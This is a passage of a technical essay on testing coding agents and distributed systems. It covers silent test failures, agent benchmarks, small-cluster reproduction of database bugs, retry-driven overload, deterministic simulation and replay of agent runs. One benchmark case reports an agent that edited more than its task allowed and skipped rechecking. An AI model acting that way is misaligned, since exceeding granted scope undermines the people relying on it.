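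Coding agents also have an advantage over a booking agent, because they can often check a doubtful result by reading the file again or running the tests. But these checks can also fail without showing an error. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) studied agents whose project instructions contained an outdated test command. The test program found no tests and ended with an error, but the agents had sent its output through a second command that shows only the last lines. The shell reported success because that second command succeeded. In 19 of 40 runs with a Claude Sonnet model, the first check of the fix ran no tests. The outdated instructions did not change whether the agents fixed the bug in this study, so a score based on the final code could not have revealed the problem.

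The closest experiment on current coding agents is *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which pauses an agent partway through a task and continues from the same point twice, once as normal and once after a change, such as a colleague's edit or a tool that now needs a different request format. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the normal continuations and 25% of the changed ones. All 17 agents did worse after a change. When the change made earlier information outdated, none of them ever succeeded in both continuations.

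An agent can fail these scenarios even when its code works, because it must pass every check, including some on its procedure. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's patch passed the original tests but failed because the agent hadn't rechecked the current information after its last edit and had edited more than the task allowed. The 120 scenarios also come from only 23 versions of real projects. Still, the study is the best evidence here that strong coding agents also struggle with outdated information, as agents did in the tool-use experiments, most of which tested smaller or older models.

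A team can test for quiet faults in its own setting. In the migration, an injector could remove half the matches when the agent searches a file for calls to the old library. The team would confirm that the agent received the shortened list, then check the finished file for old calls. If the grading tests don't execute the missed calls, the agent could pass those tests with half the migration undone.

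## Large-scale database failures reproduced in small tests

Many databases spread their data over hundreds or thousands of machines, called nodes, and are supposed to keep working when some of them crash. Serious failures typically happen in large installations, but older research shows that most of them can occur on three nodes or fewer, so a small test could find them.

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied 198 severe failures, a random sample of those that users had reported in five widely used systems. Cassandra, HBase and Redis are databases, HDFS is a file system and MapReduce processes data. The researchers worked out the smallest number of nodes and events that could produce each failure:

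| | One | Up to two | Up to three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes needed | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| Events needed | 23% | 73% | 90% |

Large clusters still fail more often because they handle more varied work and have more faults, so the events that together trigger a failure are more likely to coincide. In the formula *p* = *q* × *f*, cluster size mainly raises *q*, the chance of the trigger. A tester who can produce the trigger on purpose usually doesn't need a large cluster.

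### Three ordinary events in the wrong order

When a failure needed several events, their order mattered in 88% of cases. One example comes from HDFS, which stores copies of each block of data on several nodes and has a coordinator that tracks them:

1. A user uploads a block while only one storage node is running. The coordinator lists version 100 of the block as needing another copy.
2. The user adds data to the block. The storage node now has version 101, but the coordinator's list still says 100.
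3. A second storage node starts. The coordinator asks the first node to copy version 100 to it, and the first node refuses because its version is 101.

The block stays on a single node, and its data is lost if that node fails. Each event is routine, and a test of any one of them would pass.

The git collision in the Bun migration also came from routine actions in an unlucky order, and a scripted test with two agents in one folder could reproduce it.

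According to Yuan and colleagues, a unit test can reproduce 77% of the failures, and none depended on the particular contents of a user's data. A failure that normally takes months to appear may still be quick to test. For instance, HBase splits a table only after it has grown past a certain size, but a test can start the split directly.

However, reproducing a known failure is much easier than finding it beforehand. These systems already had unit tests, and some had tools that injected random errors, yet all 198 failures reached users. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend starting from the code that handles an error and working backwards to a test that reaches it.

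### An error handler that shut down a cluster

Forty-eight of the failures were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data. In 92% of these, the software had detected an error that needn't have been serious and then handled it badly. This happened in only 25% of the other failures.

One such handler ran when an HDFS storage node registered with the coordinator. In simplified form, it looked like this:

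```java
try {
    namenode.registerDatanode();
} catch (Throwable t) {
    System.exit(-1);
}
```

The developers wanted a node to shut down if its software version was wrong. But the handler caught `Throwable`, Java's broadest category of error, which includes temporary errors. When a brief problem in the coordinator caused a temporary error, every storage node shut itself down. The developers fixed this by catching the temporary error separately and retrying. A test for this bug would need only one storage node, a stand-in coordinator that returns the error once, and a check that the node is still running afterwards.

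Yuan and colleagues sorted the catastrophic failures by how hard the faults would have been to find:

| Share | Fault | How developers could find it |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | An obvious mistake, such as an empty or unfinished handler | Read the handler or scan it automatically |
| 23% | A handler that fails whenever it runs | Execute every line of the handler once |
| 34% | A situation the developers had not foreseen | Know the system and imagine the situation |
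| 8% | No faulty error handling | Other methods |

The first two rows make up the 58% that simple tests or checks could have caught. In one of the unforeseen situations, a client computer with faulty memory reported almost every block it read as corrupt. HDFS accepted the reports without checking the blocks and marked the blocks as lost for everyone.

The researchers built a program called Aspirator to find the obvious mistakes. For each instruction that can raise an error, it locates the handler and warns if the handler does nothing except perhaps write to a log, contains a note such as "TODO", or catches a broad category of errors and shuts the program down. It doesn't warn about an empty handler if the code just after it deals with the problem.

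Aspirator checked nine systems in under 15 seconds each. It found 121 bugs and 379 bad practices, and gave 115 false alarms. The researchers reported 171 of the cases to developers, who confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17. The researchers also ran Aspirator on its own code and found five empty handlers.

The sample shows that developers can check error handling first, and the same applies to code that agents write. It contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often error handling works. In the migration example, the agent left a call to a missing function in the code that handles a full disk. A scan like Aspirator's would miss this bug because the handler isn't empty, but any test that executed the call would fail. The team could list every error handler that the agent changed and require a test that reaches each one, which is far less work than testing every possible sequence of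 events.

### Bugs that need hundreds of nodes

A few failures depend on size. In Yuan and colleagues' sample, only one needed ten nodes or more. It occurred when over 1,024 clients connected to Redis at once and exceeded an operating system limit. Redis mishandled the resulting error, and the whole cluster hung. A tester might reproduce even this failure with fewer clients by lowering the limit or using a stand-in that returns the same error.

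Other bugs have no such error to imitate, because the software becomes too slow as the system grows. In *ScaleCheck* (2019), Stuardo, Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues collected 55 bugs that users had reported from clusters of 100 to 1,900 nodes. In 52 of them, the cause was a loop over data that grows with the system, such as a list of all the nodes. A later thesis from the same project, *Towards Scale-Checkable Systems* (2022), covers more than 350 such faults. The researchers looked specifically for bugs of this kind, so neither collection shows how common they are.

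One of the 55 failures affected Cassandra clusters as they started up. Every second, each node sends its view of the cluster to other nodes, which update their own. During startup, the work for an update grew with the cube of the number of nodes. If an update took 2 milliseconds with 32 nodes, it would take 512 times as long with 256 nodes, or about one second. Updates would then arrive faster than a node could process them. Nodes with a backlog passed on old information, so other nodes wrongly marked some of their peers as dead. When the delayed updates arrived, those peers were marked alive again, and the cycle repeated thousands of times.

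Stuardo and colleagues found a way to expose such bugs on one computer:

1. Increase the number of nodes step by step to about 30 and record which lists grow. The failure doesn't occur yet, but its likely cause is already visible.
2. Search the code for loops over those lists, and write tests that run the most suspicious ones.
3. Run all the nodes inside one program, with shared queues and a small number of shared workers. Starting each node as a separate program worked for only about 50 nodes.
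4. In a first, slow run, save the input, output and duration of each heavy calculation, as well as the order of messages.
5. In later runs, replace each of those calculations with a pause of the recorded length, then return the saved output.

The pauses are necessary when every node is busy, because hundreds of nodes would otherwise compete for a few processor cores and run far more slowly than in reality. With 256 nodes, the real Cassandra cluster wrongly changed a node's status about 2,000 times. The simulation on one computer produced 21,000 wrong changes without the pauses and a realistic number with them. For this bug, the first run took two hours and each later run 15 minutes. The method reproduced ten known bugs and found four new ones, simulating up to 512 nodes on a 16-core computer.

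A developer could apply the first step to a harness that runs many agents. Suppose each agent reads the latest messages from all agents, including itself, in every round. Three agents make nine reads per round and a hundred make 10,000. With 5, 10 and 20 agents, the developer would count 25, 100 and 400 reads, which is enough to recognise that reads grow with the square of the number of agents. The developer can script the agents, so the test needs no calls to a model.

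### Retries that keep a service overloaded

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes how a temporary problem can leave a service permanently overloaded, often because of retries.

Suppose a service can process 10,000 requests per second and normally receives 9,000. Callers give up on a request after a few seconds and retry it up to three times. A short outage creates a queue so long that callers give up on every request before the service reaches it. The service then uses all its capacity on these abandoned requests. Each new request now leads to four attempts, for a total of 36,000 per second, so the queue can't shrink even after the outage ends. The service would recover only if new requests fell below 2,500 per second, a quarter of its capacity.

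The load grows much faster if several layers of software retry independently. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its book on running reliable services, gives an example with three layers that each make up to four attempts. If the database keeps failing, the back end calls it four times for each request. The front end sends the back end four requests, which makes 16 calls. The user's web page sends the front end four requests, so a single click leads to

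4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls

In a coding agent, the model can add another layer of retries, because it may call a tool again after the harness has used up its own.

A small test can detect this multiplication by sending one request through all the real layers to a stand-in database that always fails and counts the calls. Google recommends retrying at only one layer where possible, limiting the retries of a whole process to a budget such as 60 per minute, and making the waits between retries increasingly long and randomly varied. In the example above, waits alone would not be enough. If new requests keep arriving at the same rate and each still makes four attempts, the total eventually reaches 36,000 attempts per second.

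*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified at least 21 metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of them. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade were metastable. Public reports favour severe incidents and often leave out details, so these figures are a poor measure of how common such failures are overall. The reports do show how much damage the failures can cause, including an outage at IBM that lasted more than three days.

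These failures depend on load relative to capacity, so a test can use a small service with low capacity. Huang and colleagues reproduced several types of these failures in example applications. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models of queues with simulations to predict when a service is vulnerable. A direct test would run the service at its normal load, cause a short outage, and keep the same load going after the outage ends, when the failure would appear. The service should return to its earlier success rate.

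Before starting a hundred agents, the migration team could test its harness in the same way by running three agents with a limit of a few requests per minute. This would trigger the retry branch that wrongly marks files as done and show whether the agents recover after a temporary overload.

### FoundationDB's simulated clusters

The methods so far require developers to suspect a particular handler, loop or retry rule. Deterministic simulation testing searches more widely. It runs a whole system in an artificial environment, injects faults at random, and can repeat any run exactly. FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* describes how the developers of the database FoundationDB do this:

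1. The simulator runs an entire cluster as a single process with one thread, so the operating system can't change the order of events. It also controls the clock, the network and the disks.
2. A starting number, called the seed, determines every random choice, including message delays and which machines fail and when.
3. The simulated clock can skip periods when nothing happens, so the simulation covers about ten hours of operation in one hour.
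4. A test program uses the database and checks a rule. In one test, the records form a ring, and every change should leave the ring intact. If changes made at the same time interfere with each other, the ring breaks.
5. When a check fails, developers run the same code with the same seed and see the same failure again.

The developers run tens of thousands of simulations every night. If a harmful sequence of events occurs in one run in a thousand, they can reproduce the failure in a single run with the seed, but might need another thousand runs without it.

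The choice of faults also matters. FoundationDB's engineers competed informally to invent faults that exposed the hardest bugs. The winning method chooses a random group of nodes, cuts their network connections one by one over a few seconds, and restores them in a different random order.

A simulator can test only the behavior it models. If its clock jumps from event to event, a slow calculation may seem to take no time, and the test would miss the Cassandra bug. ScaleCheck's pauses restore that time, so the bug still appears. Besides simulation, FoundationDB runs performance tests every night and tests hardware failures separately.

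### Replaying an agent's run

Most of this also applies to harnesses, since they are ordinary programs. *AgentBug-Smith* (2026) collected 200 reproducible harness bugs from real projects and notes that such bugs often appear only in particular states, as the database failures did. However, Joshi found that a simulated clock had hidden a real wait, which was one reason unit tests passed while the installed program was wrong. A few tests should therefore use the real clock.

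The model itself is harder to control. Setting a seed doesn't reliably make a commercial model repeat its answer, because the answer also depends on the provider's servers. The provider may also change the model, so *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, doesn't promise exact replay of calls to remote models. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) found that a local model replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed. For hosted models, it measures how often the replayed actions match the originals.

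Developers can avoid the problem by recording the model's replies. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a method that replays some parts of a recorded run and executes the others with new code. In the migration, the team could replay the model's replies and the rate-limit error while running the current retry code. The test would fail on the version that marks the file as done and pass on the repaired one. In the paper's experiment, such tests correctly separated faulty code from repaired code and harmless changes for all six recorded failures. However, the model's replies were simulated even in the original runs, so the experiment is mainly evidence about the replay method.

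A recorded reply is useful only if the model would still receive essentially the same request. If a developer rewrites an error message, the recording still contains the model's response to the old message, so the developer can only find out whether the change helps by running the real model again.

Recorded replies also limit which harness bugs a simulation can reach. Each of the 255 bugs that Chen and colleagues collected occurred only after a particular model output. If none of a simulator's scripted replies contained that output, it could try millions of combinations of delays and crashes without finding the bug. Developers can add unusual replies from real runs to the script, but a new model may produce others that nobody has recorded.
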